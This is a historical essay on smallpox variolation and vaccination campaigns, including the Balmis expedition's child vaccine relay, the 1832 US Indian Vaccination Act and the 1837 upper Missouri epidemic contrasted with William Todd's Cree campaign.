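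In North America, variolation probably widened the gap between colonists and Native peoples for a time. In 1777 George Washington ordered it for all recruits who had not had smallpox, and tens of thousands of soldiers underwent it. Two years later, Creeks and Cherokees were dying of smallpox in Georgia, as Elizabeth Fenn describes in *Pox Americana* (2001). The same wave of epidemics reached the northern Plains in 1781, where people did not have variolation. British officers knew how smallpox spread and used it as a weapon. During a siege in 1763, the commander at Fort Pitt sent Native warriors blankets from the smallpox ward. The authorities in Upper Canada, now Ontario, did not allow the variolation of Mohawk people until 1796.

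Variolation was also hard to use far from an outbreak, because it required live smallpox. Officials in Spanish America usually waited until an epidemic was close, and in western Chiapas they seem to have started too late, after the disease had spread widely. Bringing the virus to a healthy region in advance could start an epidemic. British doctors took smallpox material to Australia in 1788 for variolation, and Bennett thinks it may have led indirectly to the epidemic that struck Aboriginal people near the British settlement the following year. Cowpox vaccine, which reached Spanish America in the early 1800s, could not start a smallpox epidemic.

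## What did the Balmis expedition achieve?

Cowpox vaccine was safer than variolation, but it was hard to get across the Atlantic. In November 1803 the Spanish crown sent it to the Americas as a live infection in the arms of 22 boys. The physician Francisco Xavier Balmis led the expedition, which became the first official mass vaccination campaign in Spanish America. Balmis, his colleagues and the local doctors working with them probably vaccinated about 200,000 people. Smallpox then disappeared from some places for years, but it returned to others within a generation.

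### Jenner's vaccine and the problem of moving it

People who milked cows sometimes caught cowpox, a mild disease that raised blisters on their hands. The English doctor Edward Jenner noticed that they did not seem to get smallpox afterward. On May 14, 1796, Jenner took fluid from a blister on a milkmaid's hand and put it into the skin of James Phipps, an eight-year-old boy. Six weeks later he deliberately exposed the boy to smallpox, and the boy stayed well, according to East Carolina University's *The Spanish Royal Maritime Vaccination Expedition to the New World 1803-1806*. Jenner published the method in 1798. Doctors could pass cowpox from one person's arm to the next, so they needed a sick cow only to start the chain.

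Cowpox was hard to find outside a few regions. Farmers in parts of England, Germany and northern Italy knew of it, but farmers in Spain and the Americas did not, according to Duro-Torrijos (2026) in *Technological resources during the early dissemination of the smallpox vaccine in Europe*. Officials in Havana offered 400 pesos to anyone who found it in local cattle, but nobody claimed the money. In 1803 a surgeon spent six months inspecting Mexican farms for the viceroy without finding a case.

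Vaccine from Europe usually spoiled on the way. Fluid dried onto cotton cracked and lost its effect, and fluid dried onto a steel lancet could rust the blade. Sealing the fluid between two glass plates with wax worked better. Doctors used these plates to send vaccine all over Spain, but the ones that a Madrid physician sent to Havana failed. Preserved vaccine had reached Newfoundland in 1800, according to BBVA OpenMind, but it was unreliable in warm climates. The Spanish government also ordered two dozen airtight glass vials of vaccine from London. After the expedition had sailed, surgeons tried this vaccine on seven people, with disappointing results.

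José Flores, who had organized variolation in Guatemala, proposed using two fast ships to carry the vaccine in infected cows, in boys and on glass plates, in case one method failed. The government thought this too expensive and chose Balmis's plan, which relied on children alone.

### How the relay worked

Before the ship left La Coruña, in northwestern Spain, a doctor vaccinated two boys. After nine or ten days their blisters were full of fresh fluid, which the doctor put into the arms of two more boys. The doctor repeated this every nine or ten days across the ocean, using a new pair each time because the previous boys were becoming immune and could not carry the vaccine again. Using two boys at a time, with several punctures each, kept the chain going if one boy fell ill or his vaccination failed.

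The carriers had to be people who had never had smallpox, variolation or vaccination, which ruled out most adults. Balmis wanted children aged five to eight, but *The journey of the vaccine against smallpox* (Tuells and Duro-Torrijos, 2015) lists boys as young as three. The boys came from foundling hospitals in La Coruña and Santiago de Compostela. Isabel Zendal, who ran the La Coruña foundling home, looked after them on the voyage.

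Eleven pairs of children could keep the vaccine alive for 99 to 110 days. The ship stopped in the Canary Islands and Puerto Rico and reached Venezuela 111 days after leaving Spain. Local children could extend the chain, but Balmis had failed to recruit enough of them in Puerto Rico and arrived with only one child whose blisters were still usable. The doctors immediately vaccinated 28 children in the port of Puerto Cabello.

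The relay could also break if boys infected each other too soon. On the later voyage from Mexico to the Philippines, the children slept piled together on the floor and bumped into one another as the ship rolled. Seven caught cowpox by accident. Balmis thought a longer crossing would have ended the mission.

### The route and the vaccination boards

According to *Divine Interventions* (Yero, 2022), the king authorized the expedition on June 6, 1803, after the city council of Bogotá pleaded for help with a smallpox epidemic. The ship left on November 30 and reached Puerto Rico on February 9, 1804. After about seven weeks in Venezuela, Balmis learned that the doctor the crown had sent ahead to Bogotá was dead, and he divided the expedition in May.

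Balmis took one group to Cuba, Yucatán and central Mexico, then sailed to the Philippines in February 1805 with 26 Mexican boys. He then carried the vaccine to Macao and Canton and returned to Spain in 1806. The deputy director, José Salvany, led the other group through what are now Colombia, Ecuador, Peru and Bolivia. He survived a shipwreck, lost an eye while travelling up the Magdalena River, and died in Cochabamba in 1810, still trying to reach Buenos Aires.

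Balmis and Salvany knew that one round of vaccination would not protect children born later, so they trained local doctors, handed out a manual and set up vaccination boards in the main cities. Each board had to keep a supply of live vaccine, send it to surrounding towns and record who received it. Caracas had the first board on the American mainland.

Vaccine was hard to keep alive in a small town for much the same reason that measles dies out there. The chain of vaccinations needs a steady supply of children who have never had cowpox or smallpox. Vaccinating two children every nine or ten days takes 73 to 81 children a year. If births equal 3.5% of the population, it takes a town of roughly 2,200 people to supply them, and more if many infants die. Vaccinating every child at once also uses up the carriers for the following months. Smaller towns therefore had to get fresh vaccine from elsewhere.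 In the 1840s, officials in Yucatán gave each locality a dozen pieces of glass for collecting it.

### Vaccine that arrived before Balmis

The vaccine had reached most of the colonial capitals before the expedition did, according to the dates in *The Smallpox Vaccine in Latin America* (Pérez Pérez and Vallejo, 2023).

| Place | Vaccine arrived or first used | Expedition arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Puerto Rico | November 28, 1803 | February 9, 1804 |
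| Cuba | February 12, 1804 | May 26, 1804 |
| Mexico City | April 25, 1804 | August 1804 |
| Guatemala City | June 1804 | December 3, 1804 |
| Lima | October 23, 1805 | May 23, 1806 |
| Chile | October 9, 1805 | December 1807 |

Vaccine reached Puerto Rico from the nearby Danish island of St. Thomas two days before Balmis left Spain. By the time the expedition landed, the surgeon Francisco Oller had vaccinated more than 1,500 people. Balmis called Oller inept and dismissed the vaccinations as ineffective, but Oller's vaccine was good enough to send on to Cuba and Venezuela.

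Preserved vaccine often survived these shorter journeys. It went to Guatemala by ordinary mail and from Buenos Aires to Chile on glass. People also carried it in their bodies. One traveler had a ten-year-old son and two servants vaccinated the day before leaving Puerto Rico for Cuba. In July 1805 a Portuguese slave ship brought the vaccine to Montevideo. Pérez Pérez and Vallejo write that it came on glass, but Tarrago (2001), in *The Balmis-Salvany Smallpox Expedition*, writes that it came in the vaccinated arms of enslaved people from Brazil. It spread from Montevideo to Buenos Aires, which the expedition never reached.

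Pérez Pérez and Vallejo want more recognition for the Spanish navy surgeons behind many of these efforts, most of whom trained in Cádiz, where both authors work. Even so, their dates show that the big cities would have had the vaccine without Balmis. The expedition's larger contribution was to extend vaccination beyond those cities. The virologist José Esparza points out in *The First Global Vaccination Expedition Set Sail in 1803* (Seo, 2022) that none of the places that got the vaccine earlier had an organized campaign to vaccinate the whole population.

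Lima already had vaccine when Salvany arrived, but local doctors were selling it on glass plates or scraps of taffeta, and the city council saw no need for a free campaign. The viceroy ordered mass vaccination, but people ignored the decrees. By August 1806, vaccine had been in the city for ten months, and only people who could pay had access to it. That month a new viceroy took office and backed Salvany, whose vaccinations in Peru reached 22,726.

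In Mérida, the capital of Yucatán, Balmis made things worse by insisting on revaccinating people whom a navy surgeon had already vaccinated. The residents were so angry that the expedition nearly ran out of people to keep its vaccine alive.

### How many people did it vaccinate?

No complete count exists. The table adds up the main regional figures.

| Region | People vaccinated | Source |
|---|---|---|
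| Venezuela, to May 1804 | 12,000 | Tuells and Duro-Torrijos |
| New Granada, to March 1805 | 56,324 | Pérez Pérez and Vallejo |
| Cuenca and Loja, in Ecuador | 10,500 | Tarrago |
| Peru | 22,726 | Tarrago |
| Mexico | about 100,000 | East Carolina University |
| Philippines | more than 20,000 | Tuells and Duro-Torrijos |
| Total | about 220,000 | |

The total leaves out Chile, Bolivia and Central America, and some local counts may overlap. The Mexican figure, which is an estimate, makes up nearly half of it. Seo reports a lower range of 100,000 to 150,000 for the Americas, which would be hard to reconcile with 100,000 in Mexico alone. Balmis calculated that the expedition and its branches had vaccinated up to a million people. The historian Gabriela Soto Laveaga mentions this figure in Mexico News Daily's *An 1800s vaccine campaign in Mexico offers lessons in beating Covid* but says it is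 unclear whether it is true. The regional figures add up to only about a fifth of it. Balmis's figure could be closer to the truth if it included people whom local boards vaccinated later, but there is no way to check.

Some of the individual counts are supported by records. In an interview in *La Real Expedicción Filantrópica de la Vacuna* (Ramírez Martín, Brizola and colleagues, 2026), the historian Susana Ramírez Martín says that municipal archives along the route still hold lists of vaccinations and the boards' minute books. But in Mexico, many records burned during the war of independence. Counts of vaccinations can also overstate how many people became immune, because some vaccinations failed and some people were already immune.

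Even if the expedition vaccinated 100,000 people in Mexico, that would have done little on its own. Mexico had five to six million inhabitants and a birth rate of 3.5%, so about 175,000 to 210,000 children were born every year. The vaccinations would have covered only about half of one year's births, and they would have exceeded the 70,000 variolations of the 1790s by only a little. Mexico could get close to herd immunity only if local vaccinators continued the work every year.

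### Did the vaccine reach Indigenous communities?

Nobody knows how many of those vaccinated were Indigenous. Officials could have recorded this, since the lists of the 26 Mexican boys who went to the Philippines give a racial category for most of them. Two of the boys appear as Indian in one list and mestizo, or mixed, in the other.

Salvany's journey offers the best evidence that the vaccine reached Indigenous people. Tarrago describes a warm welcome in Andean villages. In one Indigenous village on the way to Trujillo, people asked for the vaccine, and a delegation of Andean gentry came from nearby Chocope to get it. Indigenous people in Cajamarca danced in Salvany's honor. These stories were good publicity for the king, so they are weak evidence of how most communities felt.

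The government's own account went further, stating that the vaccine had reached even the unconverted peoples of Pimería Alta, in what is now northern Sonora and southern Arizona. The account appeared in the *Madrid Gazette* in October 1806, and the English surgeon John Ring published a translation the following January at the end of a letter, *Mr. Ring's Case of Angina Pectoris*. But Ramírez Martín says that Balmis went no farther north than Durango because of fighting between Apaches and Comanches. Someone else could have taken the vaccine on to Pimería Alta, but the *Gazette* gave no numbers.

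Distance and poverty kept many people from being vaccinated. The historian Paul Ramírez told Mexico News Daily that officials overlooked some Indigenous communities because they were too far away. Poor people complained that going to be vaccinated cost them a day's wages. Andrade argues in *The Balmis expedition of 1803 and the debate about the merits* that most Indigenous people went unvaccinated because they lived far from the towns where the boards met. That is plausible, but Andrade offers no figures, and the Andean villages were exceptions.

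In Yucatán, vaccinators did travel beyond the capital into the countryside, where most people were Maya. *Cien años de vacunación en Yucatán, México, 1802-1902* (Wan Moguel, 2026) reports that one toured several rural districts in 1806, and that the official in charge later claimed to have vaccinated more than 3,000 children around Valladolid. Wan Moguel found no documents to confirm that number. Official sources report little opposition in these years, partly because parish priests persuaded people who hesitated. By 1848, the government was complaining that many parents feared the procedure or distrusted the vaccinators.

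### Did the boards last, and did smallpox deaths fall?

The early reports were very favorable. In 1813 the *Report of the National Vaccine Establishment*, a British body that promoted vaccination, included a statement by Andrés Bello, a former secretary of the Caracas vaccination board. Bello wrote that smallpox had vanished from the province within months of Balmis's arrival. He said it had returned twice, in thinly populated places on the coast that could not maintain a supply of vaccine, and had infected only the unvaccinated. In Havana, doctors vaccinated 9,315 people in 1810, and the public cemetery had no smallpox burials for two years. Tomás Romay deserves part of the credit for Havana's results, because he introduced the vaccine there before Balmis arrived and then ran the city's vaccination board for many years.

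The other statement from London, by the Mexican priest Servando de Mier, is less convincing. Mier wrote that practically everyone in Mexico had been vaccinated and that the country had gone 14 years without smallpox. But Mexico had gone 19 years without an epidemic before 1779, with no vaccine. Mier also believed vaccine was easy to replace because cows in Puebla and Michoacán carried cowpox. Balmis had reported finding it there in 1804, and the *Madrid Gazette* had cited this as one reason the vaccine would last. When Balmis returned to Mexico around 1810, it turned out that a swindler had infected a cow to collect a 12-peso prize. Local cattle did not carry the disease, so if the human chain broke, someone had to bring in vaccine from elsewhere.

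Balmis found mixed progress on that visit, and the war of independence then disrupted vaccination until about 1817. In Yucatán, special boards began work in 1811 but slowed down within the year, when the governor left and the boards' secretary resigned. An especially deadly smallpox epidemic struck in 1825, and there were eight more by 1875. The last of these killed about 15,000 people in the state of Yucatán. Wan Moguel thinks the 1825 epidemic probably happened because too few people had been vaccinated, although the vaccine may also have failed in some cases. From 1847 a long war between the state and Maya rebels took money away from public health.

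Ramírez Martín says the expedition lowered mortality and helped the population grow. This is probably right for Caracas and Havana, at least for the first several years. Yucatán had the same expedition and vaccine, but vaccination there depended on a few officials and faltered when they left.

### The crown's motives

The crown also had a financial interest in saving lives. Tuells and Duro-Torrijos write that Spain's rulers believed a larger population made the empire more productive, and Tarrago adds that a shrinking labor force threatened the royal treasury with serious losses. Indigenous people did much of the work in the colonies and paid a special tax, so the crown had reason to vaccinate both them and the colonists. According to Andrade, this tax and church tithes paid for the expedition, which would mean that many of the people who funded it never got the vaccine.

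King Carlos IV also had personal reasons for the expedition, since smallpox had scarred one of his daughters in 1798 and killed other relatives. Yero has called the expedition a kind of restitution for bringing smallpox to the Americas, though she also says the king took a long time to answer the colonies' request. Politics mattered too, and the *Madrid Gazette* boasted that chiefs in the Visayan Islands of the Philippines, long at war with Spain, laid down their arms in gratitude for the vaccine.

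### The children who carried the vaccine

The crown promised to feed and educate the Spanish boys until they could earn a living, and to send them home. Two of the 22 died during the expedition, and the rest never went back to Spain. In Mexico City the viceroy put them in a poorhouse with beggars, where the older ones had to carry lights at burials. In 1809 the government ordered their release, but a year later four were still there.

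News of this treatment spread, and many Mexican parents refused to lend their children for the Pacific voyage. Most of the 26 boys who went had at least one known parent, and most of the families received 16 pesos. Two boys died on the return journey. The others got back to Mexico in 1807, and the viceroy sent them home without the promised support. One father counted 19 scars on his son. Balmis protested on behalf of both groups for years.

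The authorities in Havana had provided no carriers for the next stage, so Balmis recruited a young army drummer and bought three enslaved girls. They carried the vaccine to Yucatán. Yero says Mexico kept importing enslaved people from Cuba as vaccine carriers even after it became independent and abolished slavery.

Andrade argues that the expedition used the children merely as a means to an end, since none of them could consent. Defenders usually say it is unfair to judge Balmis by modern standards, because slavery was legal and people were only beginning to think of children as needing special protection. Andrade partly accepts this but replies that Balmis had to use orphans because families would not give up their own children, which shows that people at the time understood the danger.

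The expedition's own documents strengthen that reply. According to MD (1972), the royal decree required permission from any known parents of the foundlings, so the idea of consent was familiar. Balmis wrote that no parent could hand over a child to an unknown foreigner. Breaking a promise to educate a child was also wrong by the standards of 1803, as the government admitted when it ordered officials to keep the promise.

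A better defense is that the vaccine protected the children who carried it, and that sending it this way saved many other lives. But the boys could have been vaccinated in Spain without making the voyage, and it is unclear how many lives depended on the relay, since preserved vaccine reached many cities first. Balmis could not have known in 1803 that it would, when shipments to the Caribbean kept failing. None of this excuses how officials treated the children afterward, which protected no one from smallpox. Nobody knows what became of the three girls.

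## Whom did the 1832 Indian Vaccination Act protect when smallpox returned?

In 1832 the United States Congress paid for doctors to vaccinate Indigenous people against smallpox, and let the secretary of war decide which peoples they would visit. By 1841 federal doctors had vaccinated tens of thousands, mostly people who lived near settlers, traded with Americans or were about to lose their land. No federal doctor went as far up the Missouri River as the Mandan villages. When smallpox traveled up the river in 1837, it killed about nine-tenths of the Mandan. Farther north, a fur company that kept vaccine in its warehouses protected most of the Cree from the same epidemic.

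### What Congress paid for

Smallpox spread across the central Plains in 1831 and 1832, and federal agents there begged Washington for help. The government was preparing to move another 72,000 Indigenous people from the East into the region. *Lewis Cass and the Politics of Disease* (Pearson, 2003) describes how the Baptist missionary Isaac McCoy lobbied members of Congress for vaccine, and how Southern members resisted. Some wanted to halve the budget because the Indians had already had smallpox. Senator Buckner of Missouri called them "our natural enemy" and doubted that the Constitution allowed such aid. The Senate still passed the bill 31 to 10, and it became law on May 5, 1832.

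The Indian Vaccination Act provided $12,000 and set doctors' pay at $6 a day. It was meant for tribes on the "frontier" but did not define the word, so the secretary of war, Lewis Cass, had to decide which tribes qualified. The following February, in *Vaccination—Indians*, Cass gave Congress copies of the instructions to federal agents. The agents had to explain vaccination, win people's confidence and have the doctors list everyone who accepted. Doctors who traveled got the full $6 a day, while an army surgeon who stayed at a post and vaccinated visitors got $6 for every hundred people.

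Historians disagree about why a government that was driving Indigenous people from their homes also paid to vaccinate them. Bloch Rubin (2020), in *State Preventive Medicine*, finds that the government was concerned for Indigenous people's welfare and also wanted to make removal more efficient. Isenberg, in *An Empire of Remedy*, emphasizes the United States' weakness on its frontier, where officials feared smallpox and hoped that vaccine would win over Indigenous nations allied with Britain or Mexico. Settlers supported the Act because they feared catching smallpox from Indigenous people, according to the National Library of Medicine's *1832*, although the infection had more often spread the other way.

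The government had the most reason to vaccinate Native people who lived near settlers or would soon be moved, because it feared infection and was planning removals. Its rivalry with Britain should also have given it a reason to vaccinate the peoples of the upper Missouri, who could take their furs to British posts instead of American ones.

### Where the money went

Elbert Herring, the commissioner of Indian affairs, drew up the accounts for the program's first season, which run through January 1833.

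| Use of the $12,000 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Paid out | $5,717.00 |
| Promised but not yet collected | $2,475.50 |
| Uncommitted | $3,807.50 |

The first row includes $1,085.50 for work that doctors had done before the Act passed. The department also allotted $800 to an expedition led by the agent Henry Schoolcraft, who according to Pearson was mainly interested in mapping Chippewa country and finding metal ores. The expedition's doctor vaccinated 2,070 people.

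Herring admitted that doctors had not yet visited some tribes. He told Congress that the doctors could do everything important in the next season with the money left over, and would probably not need all of it. He suggested spending part of the balance on medical care for people on the journey west. Pearson finds that the whole $3,807.50 eventually went to medical costs of removal other than vaccination.

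### How many people did the doctors vaccinate?

The usual figure for the number of people vaccinated in the first season is 17,045. This equals the sum of the legible entries in Herring's table, 10,206, and the 6,839 eastern Creeks whom Pearson lists. Herring recorded that the payment for vaccinating the Creeks covered work done before the Act. So about 40% of the people counted in the first season were probably vaccinated before the program began.

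Pearson estimates that doctors had vaccinated between 38,745 and 54,416 people by 1841, after Congress added another $5,000 in 1839. The lower figure includes 21,036 vaccinations that doctors and agents had reported by the end of 1839 and 9,471 that they reported late. The remaining 8,238 are the people counted in a census of tribes south of Lake Superior. Pearson assumes they were all vaccinated because agents concentrated on the area, but the census only counted how many people lived there. The reported vaccinations alone total 30,507.

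Pearson gets the upper figure by dividing $14,692.50 in spending by an average cost of 27 cents per person. Herring's accounts give an average of about 34 cents ($5,717 for 17,045 people), which would lower the estimate to about 43,800. Pearson also writes that $13,192.50 would have covered about 38,745 people at 27 cents each, but the correct number is about 48,900, so the spending does not confirm the lower figure. A total between 30,000 and 45,000 seems most likely, though some doctors were too busy to keep records and others raised their estimates to compensate.

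Isenberg estimates that the program vaccinated about 50,000 people, roughly a tenth of the Indigenous population of the United States. That was too few for herd immunity across the country, but the vaccine could protect particular communities if most of their people accepted it.

Even peoples whom the government planned to move were not always vaccinated. The department set aside $300 to vaccinate the Choctaw, but some 15,000 of them went unvaccinated. One group refused because they were more worried about cholera, and another went without vaccine because their doctor died of cholera. Many of the Chickasaw traveled west unvaccinated and caught smallpox in 1838. The army sent a man to vaccinate the whole Choctaw nation that spring, but smallpox was still spreading among the Choctaw and their neighbors at the end of the year.

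### Why did no doctor reach the Mandan?

A boat going up the Missouri from St. Louis passed the Sioux first, then the riverside farming villages of the Arikara, Mandan and Hidatsa. The Assiniboine, who traded at Fort Union near the mouth of the Yellowstone, were next, and the Blackfoot lived beyond them.

On May 9, 1832, Cass wrote to John Dougherty, the agent in charge of vaccination along the river, that the department would in no case try to get a surgeon past the Mandan, and added, "I think not higher than the Arikaras." Pearson reads this as an order to exclude the Mandan, the Arikara and everyone upstream. Its wording ruled out the Hidatsa, Assiniboine and Blackfoot, but would have allowed a doctor to treat the Arikara and perhaps the Mandan. In practice, nobody went to any of these tribes.

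The archaeologist Michael Trimble blamed delays. The two doctors hired for the Missouri did not reach Fort Leavenworth, in what is now Kansas, until mid-July. Dougherty joined them on August 2, and one of the doctors ran out of vaccine. They also had orders to return in October. Pearson replies that the doctors found more vaccine and continued vaccinating, and that nobody had planned to send them farther up the river anyway.

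Events the next winter support Pearson. One of the doctors, Meredith Martin, wrote to Cass in late 1832 offering to go back. According to *Dr. Martin's Letter* (Varvel, 2021), Martin noted that a steamboat would leave for the mouth of the Yellowstone in early March, and he proposed to travel as far upriver as necessary and then vaccinate people on the way down. That boat would have taken him past the Mandan and Hidatsa villages. Herring turned him down on January 5, 1833.

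Neither the late start in 1832 nor a shortage of money can explain why Herring refused an early start in 1833. Twenty-six days after his refusal, he told Congress that $3,807.50 was available. Martin and his colleague had vaccinated 3,000 people for $1,824.50, or about 61 cents each. At that price, the balance would have paid for more than 6,000 vaccinations, and there were about 1,600 Mandan. A trip farther upstream would have cost more per person, but probably not four times as much.

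Cass's reasons are less clear. The historian David Ferch argued that they were economic, because trade on the upper Missouri had become expensive and violent, which made the peoples there less valuable to the United States as partners. Pearson accepts that trade mattered but puts more weight on politics. The 1825 treaties with the Mandan, Hidatsa and Arikara contained accusations that they had committed hostile acts against Americans, while none of the treaties with the vaccinated peoples did. Cass also described the Indians of the region as far beyond the reach of civilization in an 1826 article.

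Some evidence is hard to square with Pearson's explanation. The War Department also set aside $200 for the Sauk and Fox in 1832, when some of them were fighting the United States in the Black Hawk War, though nobody had collected the money by the following February. In the 2017 version of *An Empire of Remedy*, Isenberg writes that the program reached peoples both friendly and hostile to the United States. Edwin Denig, a fur trader at Fort Union, wrote that the Assiniboine had signed a treaty of friendship in 1825. Pearson says they had no treaty until 1851, but if Denig is right, a friendly treaty was not enough to get them vaccine.

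Cass set the limit deliberately, since he put it in writing before any doctor set out. His order to Dougherty did not give a reason. The peoples above the limit were far away, of little value to American traders and, in several cases, officially considered hostile, and any of these could have been his reason.

### Who wanted the vaccine?

Below Cass's limit, not everyone a doctor visited accepted vaccination. In a report quoted in Varvel's *Dr. Martin Vaccinates the Lakota*, Martin estimated that he had vaccinated about half of the people he saw, or some 2,500. The others had heard that their neighbors caught smallpox from white people, and they feared that Martin wanted to give it to them too. Traders had made his work harder by refusing to give medicine to the sick, because relatives would blame the trader if the patient died. Martin expected more people to agree on a second visit, once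 they saw that the vaccine had done no harm.

Herring gave Congress a more positive account. He wrote that Indigenous people had welcomed the vaccine everywhere except among the Kansas, whose opposition he blamed on a trader.

Vaccinating half of a community would still have saved many lives. In the earlier smallpox model, it cuts deaths from about 30% of the population to 14%. But half is well short of the herd immunity threshold, and children born after Martin left had no protection.

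Archer (2023), in *Vaccination, Dispossession, and the Indigenous Interior*, argues that the federal program succeeded because Indigenous nations wanted protection. Some people sought out the vaccine and others demanded it from the government. Bloch Rubin notes that the Cherokee hired a doctor to vaccinate their people for $150 in 1806, well before the Act. In 1832 the Seneca and Shawnee of Lewistown, Ohio, refused to move west until the government vaccinated them, although according to Pearson the vaccinations did not work.

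These cases show that officials were not solely responsible for the turnout, but it is hard to know how typical they were. Bloch Rubin warns that white officials and missionaries wrote most of the surviving accounts. Archer's argument does not settle the dispute about Cass, because a program could succeed among the people it served and still leave out others who might have wanted it just as much.

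### The steamboat

In the spring of 1837 the American Fur Company sent its steamboat, the *St. Peter's*, up the Missouri with supplies. Several people on board had smallpox, and the captain refused to stop or quarantine the boat, according to Pelto's *Stopping the Spread*. The boat reached Fort Clark, beside the main Mandan village, around June 19. Three Arikara women who had caught the disease on the way got off there. They probably looked well again but could still infect others.

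The first Mandan died on July 14. That day the trader Francis Chardon wrote in his journal that several people had escaped infection because they were away from the village drying meat. By August, eight to ten people were dying every day. Chardon had no vaccine and did not try to separate the sick from the healthy.

The traders at Fort Union had no vaccine either, so they tried variolation. They took pus from Jacob Halsey, the new head of the post, who had caught smallpox on the boat but had only a mild case because of an earlier vaccination. They put it into about 30 Indigenous women and a few white men, hoping that everyone would recover before hunters came in to trade in September. Most of the patients died, although variolation usually killed only about 2%. Charles Larpenteur, one of the traders, thought that Halsey was too unhealthy to be a good source.

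They then locked the gates. When about 40 Assiniboine demanded to come in, the traders showed them a boy covered in scabs to frighten them away. More than half of the party soon died, though the traders disagreed about whether the boy had infected them. Another boat carried the disease to Fort McKenzie, where about 5,500 Blackfoot had gathered to trade. A trader warned them to stay away, but they did not think the danger justified giving up the season's goods.

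Help from Washington came too late. The government's agent for the Mandan had apparently not been near his post since before the epidemic, and William Clark, the superintendent in St. Louis, said he had learned of the epidemic only afterward. The commissioner of Indian affairs sent money and vaccine within weeks of hearing from Clark in February 1838. The Sioux agent, Joshua Pilcher, then vaccinated about 3,000 people, most of them Yankton and Santee Sioux. Clark insisted that nothing could have stopped the disease in the summer of 1837. Pearson notes that the published reports quoting Clark and Pilcher left out Cass's order.

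### William Todd's campaign

The Hudson's Bay Company, which ran the fur trade on the British side of the border, was better prepared. It had lost many of its trading partners to smallpox in the early 1780s. According to Kilt Skate's *Sir John A. and a Life-saving Policy*, the company told its employees to introduce vaccination widely among Indigenous people, but the traders were slow to do so. Peter Fidler vaccinated people around the Red River when smallpox broke out in 1819, but Pelto describes only a few haphazard efforts after that. Still, many of the company's posts had vaccine in 1837.

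They also had William Todd, a surgeon who ran the company's Swan River district from Fort Pelly, in what is now eastern Saskatchewan. On September 20, 1837, two Cree told him that "some bad disease" had reached the American fort and that its gates stayed shut. Todd guessed it was smallpox. The next day he gathered the people camped at Fort Pelly, explained the danger and offered to vaccinate them. They agreed at once, and he vaccinated 60 men, women and children.

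When they left four days later, he gave them a lancet and showed them how to vaccinate others. The Dictionary of Canadian Biography's *Todd, William* adds that he taught chiefs and healers the procedure, gave them vaccine and told them to use it on any unprotected person they met. Todd could not have visited every camp in the district, so these Indigenous vaccinators must have accounted for much of the campaign's reach. Their participation fits Archer's argument about demand, although the people at Fort Pelly had a more pressing reason to accept vaccination than the people Martin met, because smallpox was already approaching.

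In late October, Todd sent vaccine to another post at Beaver Creek, where the trader in charge had vaccinated everyone nearby by the end of November. Two men from Carlton House, on the Saskatchewan River, confirmed only on December 20 that the disease was smallpox. It had been there since October. The vaccine at Carlton House had not worked, and Edmonton House had none, so Todd sent fresh vaccine to both areas in January. Farther east, two newly vaccinated men set out from Cumberland House for Moose Lake in February, carrying the vaccine in their arms as the Spanish boys had carried it across the Atlantic. By the end of winter the epidemic had stopped spreading.

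The Dictionary of Canadian Biography calls Todd's campaign the first use of cowpox vaccine in the west, but Fidler's much smaller campaign seems to have come almost 20 years earlier.

The company could not always repeat this success. When smallpox came back up the Missouri in 1869, its chief officer in the infected region asked for vaccine in August. A political crisis at Red River interrupted deliveries, and none arrived until April.

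### How much of the difference was due to vaccine?

The 1837–38 epidemic comes close to a natural experiment, in which circumstances rather than researchers decide who gets a treatment, because the same outbreak struck peoples with and without vaccine within a few months. But nobody took a careful census before or after, and the vaccinated peoples differed from the others in several ways.

Most of the estimates below come from fur traders and agents, as reported in Distinctly Montana's *When Death Rode a Pale Horse*. The Cree assessment comes from the University of Saskatchewan, and the Hidatsa figure comes from Pelto.

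| People | Vaccine | Estimated losses |
|---|---|---|
| Mandan | none | 88% to 98% |
| Hidatsa | none | about 500 survivors |
| Arikara | none | about half, or far fewer |
| Blackfoot | little or none | about two-thirds, at least 6,000 people |
| Assiniboine | perhaps a fifth vaccinated earlier | about 60% of lodges |
| Sioux near Fort Pierre | many vaccinated in 1832 | no count, but apparently much lower |
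| Cree near Todd's posts | widespread | no count, but largely spared |

Estimates of Mandan deaths differ by source. Chardon thought in September that seven-eighths had died. Pilcher reported 31 survivors out of 1,600, but that figure may include only men. The historian Roy Meyer counted 23 men, about 40 women and perhaps 70 children, which implies a loss of about 92%. An official estimate put deaths among the Mandan, Hidatsa, Arikara, Assiniboine and Blackfoot together at 17,200. Pelto puts the loss on the upper Missouri at more than 38% of the population. US Deadly Events' *1837-38 — Smallpox, Upper Mid-West Native Tribes, esp. Dakotas, MT* quotes a historian who puts it at half for the northern Plains as a whole.

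Lack of vaccine alone does not explain why 90% of the Mandan died. Most of them had never had smallpox, since the last great epidemic had been in 1781. But in the earlier model, an epidemic after a 56-year gap kills only 25% of the population. Even if every susceptible person had died, about 14% of the population should have lived because they had survived the 1781 epidemic. Hunger, crowding and a lack of healthy people to nurse the sick probably raised the toll. Denig also reported that among the Assiniboine, most victims bled from the mouth and ears and died before any sores appeared. Distinctly Montana suggests that this was hemorrhagic smallpox, the rarest and deadliest form of the disease. If the Mandan had it too, that would help explain why so few survived.

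Distance also complicates the comparison between the Mandan and the Cree. The main Mandan village was a quarter of a mile from Fort Clark, where the steamboat brought the virus. The Cree around Fort Pelly lived hundreds of miles from the river and had months of warning. But distance did not protect everyone in the north. Smallpox reached Carlton House by October, even though it is farther from Fort Union than Fort Pelly is.

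Carlton House is therefore a better comparison for Fort Pelly than Fort Clark is, because it belonged to the same company and dealt with some of the same peoples. The Swan River and Saskatchewan districts both included grasslands where nomadic peoples hunted bison (Ray 1976, *Diffusion of Diseases in the Western Interior of Canada, 1830-1850*). In the Saskatchewan district, where vaccine was missing or useless, Todd heard that smallpox was everywhere and that many of the Plains people were dying. In his own district, Swan River, where the vaccine worked, most people escaped the disease. Nomadic life cannot explain the difference, and it had not saved the Blackfoot or the Assiniboine.

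Previous exposure may have helped some of the northern peoples. Anyone who had survived smallpox in 1819 or 1820 was immune, and so were people Fidler had vaccinated, if their protection had lasted. In the model, an epidemic after an 18-year gap kills about 12% of the population, half the share killed after a 56-year gap. This immunity would have made Todd's job easier, but it would not have prevented an epidemic.

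Accounts of the Arikara show how uncertain such comparisons are. Denig wrote that they had been through smallpox before and that few caught it this time. Chardon, who lived beside them, thought half of them died. Chardon is probably the better witness, since Denig was far upstream at Fort Union.

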